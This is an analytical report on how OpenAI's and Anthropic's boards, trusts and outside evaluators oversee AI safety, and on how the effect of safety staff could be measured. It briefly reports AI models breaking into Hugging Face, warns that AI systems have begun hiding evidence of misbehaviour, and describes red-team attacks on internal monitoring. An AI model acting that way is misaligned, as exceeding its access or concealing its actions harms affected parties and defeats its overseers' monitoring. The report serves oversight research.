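Speaking publicly has had one clear success, the change to OpenAI's exit agreements, but that concerned employees' rights, not model safety. Its effect on safety practice is harder to trace. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was not taking the care it now needed. The company replied by listing work already under way on security, outside testing and live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition Pacing the Frontier. The company would find it hard to dismiss so many signers, who could speak without first giving up their jobs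 or their access to what OpenAI was building.

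## Boards, trusts and charters at OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety staff who take a concern to the board need directors who are willing to act against the company's financial interest. Stockholders elect the directors of most companies, so few boards have much reason to do this. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body that is supposed to put the public first can choose most or all of the directors. OpenAI's is a charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who own no shares in the company.

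### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped what investors could earn and left the nonprofit's board in charge, so investors had no vote on who ran the company.

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who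 had voted against him left the board. The directors had the legal power to fire him, but the staff and Microsoft could take most of the company's value elsewhere.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that guardians of a mission can bring about what they want to prevent. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. Unilever agreed when it bought the company in 2000 to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced they would not renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and in 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman kept his job and, he says, "all the board members who cared about safety are gone".

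The comparison assumes that the directors fired Altman over safety, which is disputed. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review of the decision, but not the full report. According to the summary, the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the loss of trust was hard to separate from safety, because the board could not hold back a release it didn't know about.

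### The 2025 restructuring and its conditions

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can go to court to protect a charity's purpose and assets. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

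OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that October. The Foundation can appoint every director of the new public benefit corporation. It also received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and the cap on investors' returns disappeared. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California let the restructuring go ahead on conditions that included these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
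- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may observe.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, counting Kolter, must be people who are not also directors of the company.
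- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The committee's power matters most for releases, because it can stop a model whose risks the chief executive has accepted under the Preparedness Framework.

The main weakness is that nearly every Foundation director is also a director of the company, according to Gioino, who reports that Fried thinks they are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. Two directors from outside the company's board can object, but they can't outvote the others. The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid delays, as an ordinary investor would, though its motive is more generous. At the October 2025 price, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion that it could otherwise give away.

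OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried considers this a minor change because the conditions still require attention to safety. He worries more that if the conditions make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to loosen them.

### Musk's suit over the founding mission

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and others had accepted money for a charity and then turned it into a business for their own gain. In March 2025 a federal judge found his claim about the charity too close to call at that stage and refused to block the restructuring, but she offered an early trial. By January 2026 Musk was asking for up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them.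 On May 18 the jury ruled against Musk, according to Gioino.

Donors often struggle to enforce a charity's mission. They have given the money away, and the public is supposed to benefit from it, so the law relies mainly on attorneys general to protect the charity's purpose. Musk was also an awkward representative of the public because he owns a competitor. After the verdict, Jennings and Bonta remain the outsiders with the clearest power to hold OpenAI to its mission.

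### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic had no charity to convert, so it could design its structure from the start. Its prospectus sets out five classes of stock, and Lichtenberg (2026) explains each in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
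| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

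Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, the vote is split the same way as the public's Class A votes. Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven have been in the founders' company for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiration date.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have a financial interest in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $22 billion at the closing price on December 4, though all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

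The trustees are supposed to supply the disinterested judgment. Anthropic describes them as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. None of the four built a career in AI safety, which gives some support to Mowshowitz's view that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

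The Trust has also had less control in practice than its share allows. Under the original plan, the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). By April 2026 the board had grown to seven, and the trustees' choices filled four seats. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still vacant on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three by stockholders. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties, so for more than four months he would have decided any vote that split the board evenly between the two groups.

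### A dispute over a risky model

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that is very good at hacking, the co-founders support them, and the trustees think the safeguards are too weak.

The trustees can't veto the release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies them authority over day-to-day management and strategy. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the Trust acts as a check mostly through the board. The trustees might also hear about the release late, since the Responsible Scaling Policy normally lets management decide first and inform them afterwards.

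If all four Trust seats are filled and those directors agree with the trustees, the four can outvote the other three directors and order management to delay a model launch. But directors must use their own judgment, so one of the four might side with management. The trustees could then remove that director, but finding a replacement could easily take longer than launching the model. Anthropic can still withdraw a model after launch if it runs the model on its own servers.

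The co-founders' 50.1% doesn't help them at this stage, because stockholders don't vote on releases and Class F holders can't elect or remove the Trust's directors. The trustees should therefore win if they have four reliable directors and enough time, but they could easily lose if a seat is vacant or one director is undecided.

The co-founders could respond by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, or by trying to take away the Trust's powers.

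### Who can change the Trust's powers

loops found that Anthropic's charter lets the company convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock only if the Trust consents, so any power to override the trustees would have to come from the separate trust agreement. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the agreement's terms were still undisclosed on October 22. Anthropic filed the agreement four days later as an exhibit to its prospectus.

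Before the share sale, a supermajority of stockholders could end the Trust and remove its directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could act against stockholders' wishes. Fried thought this stockholder "kill switch" was the best feature of the design. He reasoned that trustees who can lose their positions will avoid extreme decisions, so investors can tolerate them.

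The co-founders' new share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote, changes who can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the co-founders and employees together do so. Even if an override required only a large enough share of the general vote, outside investors could not reach it without the co-founders. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier charter in which one supermajority was 85%. At that level, the co-founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A vote, and they already own some Class A shares.

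This change weakens Fried's defense. He expected investors to restrain the trustees, but the co-founders are among the people the trustees are supposed to restrain.

Much may then depend on the employees. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described their stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees lose this stock if they join a competitor, according to Rijo, so a researcher who leaves in protest for another AI company also gives up the vote. In 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive and their own interest in a share sale. Anthropic's staff might do the same, but many joined because of its stance on safety, and they could refuse to help weaken the Trust, which a formal vote lets them do without resigning.

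*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a description of the trust agreement under which the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can enforce the Trust. The public has no comparable role, so if the trustees neglected humanity's interests, the company they oversee would be one of the few parties able to take them to court.

### What public benefit status requires

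Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit, the purpose in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The statute doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that some person of sound judgment would approve.

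Directors could delay the hacking model because a serious attack might harm thousands of people, or release it because defenders need it and the revenue pays for safety research. A court would probably accept either decision if the directors studied the evidence first. OpenAI's directors face stricter rules, because the attorneys general's conditions require them to leave profit out of decisions about safety.

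Stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made a suit much easier to start. In May, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, 2% was worth about $19 billion. At the December 4 price, a safety group could qualify with about 21,800 shares. The Trust could not qualify on its own because it owns a single share with no economic rights, but it can replace directors. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so its stockholders still need 2%.

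Such suits are rare, partly because most people who own enough stock to sue bought it to make money and seldom want to force a company to earn less. The legal standard also favors directors, and a company's charter can protect them from paying damages for honest mistakes. A plaintiff who won might get a court order but no money. An outsider injured by a model could sue over the injury, but not over how the directors balanced the interests.

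### What Anthropic's public benefit reports measure

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its goals, how it measures them and how well it has met them, but does not require an outsider to check the report. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) commits the company to publishing such a report every year. The report assesses progress under five headings: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safety a universal practice backed by law, strengthening democracy and global stability, expanding prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. It ends with a commentary from the Trust.

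Many of the figures in its foreword are about how people use Claude. For example, security workers used it to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws, and the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses it to write its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are real benefits, though the number of flaws found doesn't show how many have been fixed.

In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating the gap. Claude helped people notice this problem, and a later report could measure the benefit by showing whether more women got help.

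Such figures are weak evidence that Anthropic ever put its public purpose ahead of profit, because it also earns money when people use Claude for good causes. A sale it turned down would be better evidence. In its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, Anthropic says it chose not to develop image and video generators, though they would have been "commercially attractive", so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. That choice also let the company concentrate on business customers, so the cost to Anthropic is uncertain.

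### Decisions these bodies changed

The public record contains a few clear interventions and several important decisions in which no outside body is known to have changed the result.

| Decision | Known role of the board, Trust, committee or regulators |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removes Altman, 2023 | The nonprofit's board made the decision, which lasted less than a week |
| OpenAI drops its plan to end the nonprofit's control, 2025 | OpenAI changed the plan after talks with two attorneys general |
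| OpenAI cancels the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No intervention by the Safety and Security Committee is known |
| Anthropic adds directors, 2024–2026 | The Trust chose several, including Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis |
| Anthropic makes its promise to pause conditional, February 2026 | The policy then in force required the board to consult the Trust; no objection is known |
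| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | No intervention by the Trust is known |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November 2026 | No intervention by the Trust is known |

OpenAI's committee may have done more than the table shows. In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee's members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust probably appointed both to the board.

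A board can also influence executives without voting against them, because executives who expect to lose a vote may change their plan before the board sees it. The trustees influence decisions by choosing directors who share their concerns, and if they choose well, they should rarely need to remove anyone. Frequent public disputes between the Trust and management would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

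OpenAI's retreat in May 2025 is good evidence for this argument. It gave up the part of its restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Both attorneys general could have sued to stop the restructuring, though neither did, and OpenAI publicly credited its decision to talks with them and advice from civic leaders.

But a threat influences people only if they believe someone might carry it out. Altman's return made it harder for OpenAI's directors to threaten him again, since everyone had seen what the staff would do. At Anthropic, the vacant seat is the best evidence that the Trust's unused power is weak, because trustees who were counting on their majority to restrain management would have had good reason to fill the seat quickly. Still, they may have been searching carefully for the right person, and Amodei may have consulted them on everything important in the meantime.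 The Trust could make it easier to believe that he did by naming, in its commentary in the next public benefit report, a plan that management changed because the trustees objected.

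## Measuring whether safety staff and governance change results

Good trustees should rarely need to overrule management, so counting their interventions won't measure their influence. Safety teams' influence is also hard to measure, because nobody hears about the disasters they prevent. To find out whether either group makes a company safer, researchers need to know what resources the company puts into safety, how it uses them and what happens afterwards.

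### Inputs, processes and outcomes

| Kind of measure | What it covers | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Staff, money, computing power | OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its secured computing power | Well-funded staff may have no authority |
| Process | Tests run, reports published on time | The tests that Anthropic finished three days late under its first policy | A punctual report can be wrong |
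| Outcome | Releases held back, incidents, harm | OpenAI's canceled October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Something other than safety staff may have caused it |

A company can score well on inputs and processes and still have a bad outcome. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had responders on call and a working alert, so a rater who counted staff and alerts would have given it a good mark.

Outcomes matter most to the public, but it is hard to tell what caused them. Raters therefore mostly measure processes, which leave documents behind. The scores researchers gave companies for their White House pledges and safety frameworks are largely process measures.

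### Safety staff and spending

No leading developer is known to publish a full count of its safety staff. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and asked how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named teams without giving their sizes.

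The available figures cover different groups at different times, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

| Group | Staff | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | About 25 | May 2024 | Press reports |
| OpenAI staff working on the safety of human-level AI | 16, down from about 30 | August 2024 | A former researcher's estimate |
| Z.ai's Safety Center | "10+" | Mid-2026 | The company's survey answer |
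| Anthropic employees moving to safety and security | More than 100 | November 2026 | The company's announcement |
| The whole AI safety field, inside and outside companies | About 1,100 | 2025 | A count of organizations, with an estimate for each |

The last figure is more than a year old. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people did technical work and 500 did policy and other work. The employees Anthropic transferred in November would alone equal about a sixth of the technical total, though some of them went to ordinary security work, which McAleese might not have counted.

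Headcounts also don't measure authority or experience. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, which would barely change a headcount, although one of them had been METR's technical contact there.

Spending is even harder to estimate, because companies can choose what to count as safety spending. Employing 100 people at $1 million each per year would cost $100 million, about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But computing power may cost far more than salaries. At 20% overhead, OpenAI's new monitoring would cost $200 million for every $1 billion of computing it covers. A company could count that as safety spending or as an ordinary cost of running models.

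In the survey, OpenAI pointed to the OpenAI Foundation's plan to spend $25 billion on health and "AI resilience", including at least $1 billion within a year. This money may do a lot of good, but much of it will go to medicine, and the total is a poor measure of how many people test OpenAI's own models. The spending minimum in California's proposed SB 27 would need a definition that excludes such spending.

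### Why incident counts mislead

Suppose one company has 100 incidents in a year and detects half of them, so it reports 50. Another has 200 but detects only a tenth, so it reports 20. The second company looks safer, although it had twice as many incidents.

A second, separate search of the same records would help to correct this. Suppose outside reviewers find 40 incidents in the first company's records, and the company had already found 20 of them. The company therefore probably catches about half of all incidents, so its 50 reports imply a total of about 100. If the reviewers found 30 incidents at the second company and only three were already known, its detection rate would be about a tenth and its total about 200. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

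This method underestimates the total if both searches miss the same things. That is a risk when models hide what they did, and METR warned in October that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

Planting fake incidents is another way to estimate the detection rate, because the testers know how many they planted. Outsiders have done related work. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

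Researchers comparing companies' incident counts also need to know how much each company's models were used. If one company had 200 incidents in 100 million hours of use and another had 100 in 10 million hours, their rates would be two and ten incidents per million hours. The first company's models would be safer per hour of use, though they would have done more total damage if the incidents were equally serious.

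Anthropic's break-in rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Its first search found three incidents in 141,006 hacking tests, or one in 47,000. It later scanned 481 million transcripts and reported four, or one in 120 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The larger search presumably included many conversations in which a break-in was never likely, so the 2,500-fold drop in the rate does not mean Claude became that much safer.

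A useful incident report would state how many records the company searched, how it searched them, what share of planted incidents it caught, how long the models ran with access to tools, and how serious each incident was. If the report omits the detection rate, a company that improves its monitoring will seem to become more dangerous because it finds more incidents.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known attempt to compare the companies. Its summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected public documents, news reports, test results and survey answers up to June 3. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in the domains that suited their expertise.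 The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
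| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and its grade still appears as a C+ in one place in the index's text. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new grader joined the panel. The larger changes in rank are more informative. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not return the survey.

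The graders sharply criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning their promises to pause. One grader said Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board".

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it and that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety. Readers also can't see where the panel disagreed, because individual grades are confidential and each grader chose how to weight the indicators. If three graders gave a company a B and three gave it an F, readers would see roughly a D+ and might assume that all six graders thought it mediocre.

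Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute. One of the ten under information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. The institute organized that call, and a company that runs excellent tests could reasonably decline to sign it. These two indicators can't explain the large gaps between companies, but they make it easier for a company with a low grade to dismiss the index.

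More basically, nobody has shown that higher grades predict fewer incidents. Only one of the 37 indicators directly covers the record of harm from a company's products. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because of its broad outside testing, and its models broke into Hugging Face less than six weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence. One case can't discredit an index, and a company that runs more hacking tests has more chances for such an accident. But OpenAI had said in the survey that outsiders finished testing its latest model only after staff were already using it widely internally. That answer was probably more useful than the grade for predicting what happened in July.

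### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most recent edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from December 2025, has a narrower scope. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The average fell partly because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy.

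IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, the researchers' own summary for Stanford HAI, attributes such gaps mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. That seems right but incomplete, because the companies also have different customers. IBM sells to large businesses that ask where training data came from, which few Midjourney users will ask.

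The effort a company puts into reporting also affects its score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) says that seven companies submitted reports on their own models, while the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that writes its own report can point to disclosures that an outsider might miss.

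Many of the indicators have little to do with catastrophic risk. A company could gain points by publishing its energy use and the sources of its training data without disclosing whether its models try to escape. The index is good evidence of how much companies disclose, but IBM's first place doesn't show that its models are the safest.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator can examine things that neither index measures. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

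METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, these include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

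The new terms are much better than those of a few weeks earlier. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release, it had ten business days of access to the model and relied mostly on information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic still decides whether a passage falls into one of the redaction categories. It also chose the evaluator and, as critics point out, could end the evaluator's access.

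METR has published three relevant reports since the announcement: an October 20 review of what Anthropic's Risk Report said about misalignment, and two November 5 documents on AI's acceleration of research. Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment and had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, which is far broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. Either the assessment fell under a separate agreement or the categories are broader in practice than they sound. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

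*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR accepts free use of AI companies' models, and some of its funding can be traced to donors who have invested in Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client could not legally audit that client.

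These objections to calling METR an auditor are serious, but its record suggests that the companies it evaluates don't control it. METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's doubts about the acceleration threshold in November also went against the company's judgment. METR is also less constrained by money than it was, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Outsiders still can't tell which criticisms METR softened or never made.

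Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is too favorable. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. There are also more of them. About 65 federal examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, and the bank still lost some $6.2 billion on derivatives trades in London that it had not fully explained to them. METR has an advantage, though, because examiners' reports on individual banks are normally secret.

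Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. The consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, meets this standard less clearly than METR because it announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. By December 15, Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

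### Evidence from banking

Banks have had risk officers for decades, and the 2008 financial crisis tested them all at once. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli used that test in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), a study of 72 large US bank holding companies.

They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. It combined six facts: whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience, and whether that committee met often. Most of these measure status, on the theory that a bank is more likely to listen to a risk officer it pays well.

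Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high scores before the crisis had smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during the crisis than banks with low scores. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower risk of extreme losses and higher profitability in the next. They measured that risk as a bank's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days, about 12 a year.

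The main doubt is how much a powerful risk officer reduces a bank's risk, since a cautious bank might both appoint one and make safer loans anyway. Comparing the index with the following year's risk helps show which came first, but caution could still explain both.

Other studies are less encouraging. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, found that standard features of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had either no detectable relation to bank performance or a negative one. Banks did better where the risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, found that, among 157 large US banks, those that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of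 the new, risky derivatives. One explanation the researchers offer is that traders became less careful once someone else was responsible for risk.

The studies measured different things, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Together they suggest that having a risk officer matters less than how much power the officer has. At OpenAI, the Head of Preparedness can't stop a release, and this would matter more than the size of the safety team.

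There is also decent evidence on outside supervision. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank can get more supervision than a bank of the same size in another district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, 2020) compares such similar banks and finds that those with more supervision held less risky loans and had more stable results, without growing more slowly or earning less. This comparison is more convincing about cause because a bank's rank in its district has little to do with its caution.

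Several differences limit what AI companies can learn from this evidence. Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 banks over 16 years, whereas the AI Safety Index covers nine companies. Hundreds of US banks failed between 2008 and 2012, so researchers could see which precautions had worked, but no AI company has yet caused a catastrophe. Banks also report loans and losses in a standard form, while each AI company decides for itself what counts as an incident. A bank's share price reflects much of the damage from bad loans, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

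Researchers would also need to rebuild Ellul and Yerramilli's index for AI companies, because it uses the ratio of the risk chief's pay to the chief executive's to gauge the risk chief's importance. OpenAI advertised its Head of Preparedness post at up to $555,000, while Sam Altman's reported pay for 2023 was about $76,000. The resulting ratio of about seven would overstate the safety chief's importance relative to Altman's.

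### A study that could answer the question

Because there are so few frontier AI companies, a study should compare teams and tests within each company. Several developers would agree to a common protocol, and outside researchers would publish the study design before running it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already shown that something similar is possible by giving METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

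The researchers would randomly choose which groups of tests and training runs get an independent safety reviewer who can pause them. The rest would follow the company's usual procedure. The researchers would then plant fake violations in both sets, such as an agent that appears to use a stolen password, without telling staff which alerts were fake. The main outcome would be the share of violations that led to a pause within 30 minutes, the limit OpenAI now sets for dismissing a serious alert.

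This could work with a modest sample. If the usual procedure stopped 40% of planted violations and the reviewers stopped 60%, a study with about 95 violations in each group would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Relying on real break-ins would be impractical. At the rate in Anthropic's first search, researchers would need over two million tests in each group to have the same chance of detecting that reviewers had halved the rate. The real number would be higher, because one faulty setting can cause many break-ins at once.

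The researchers would also need a measure of harm that doesn't rely on planted cases. They could search a random sample of real records from both groups, using the same method and the double count described earlier, and report serious incidents per million hours of use. Pauses can also interrupt harmless work, so the researchers should record how often reviewers did this and for how long.

Researchers can't randomly assign boards or trusts to companies, but they could track whether these bodies change decisions. Months before a major release, managers would give their planned date, safeguards and remaining tests to an outside party such as METR. After the release, researchers would compare the plan with what happened and interview those involved about each change. If managers strengthened a safeguard because they expected the trustees to object, researchers could find the change this way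 even though the trustees never voted. Managers might misstate the first plan to make the later one look better, so researchers should also check it against internal messages from the time.

Governments could make the effects of new requirements easier to measure by staggering their start dates. All six signers of the White House Accord are due to hire auditors by December 31, which leaves no comparison group. If half the companies, chosen at random, had started six months earlier, the difference between the two groups would have given some evidence of what auditors achieve. Six companies would be too few for a firm answer, but the same approach could cover dozens of separate teams and models.
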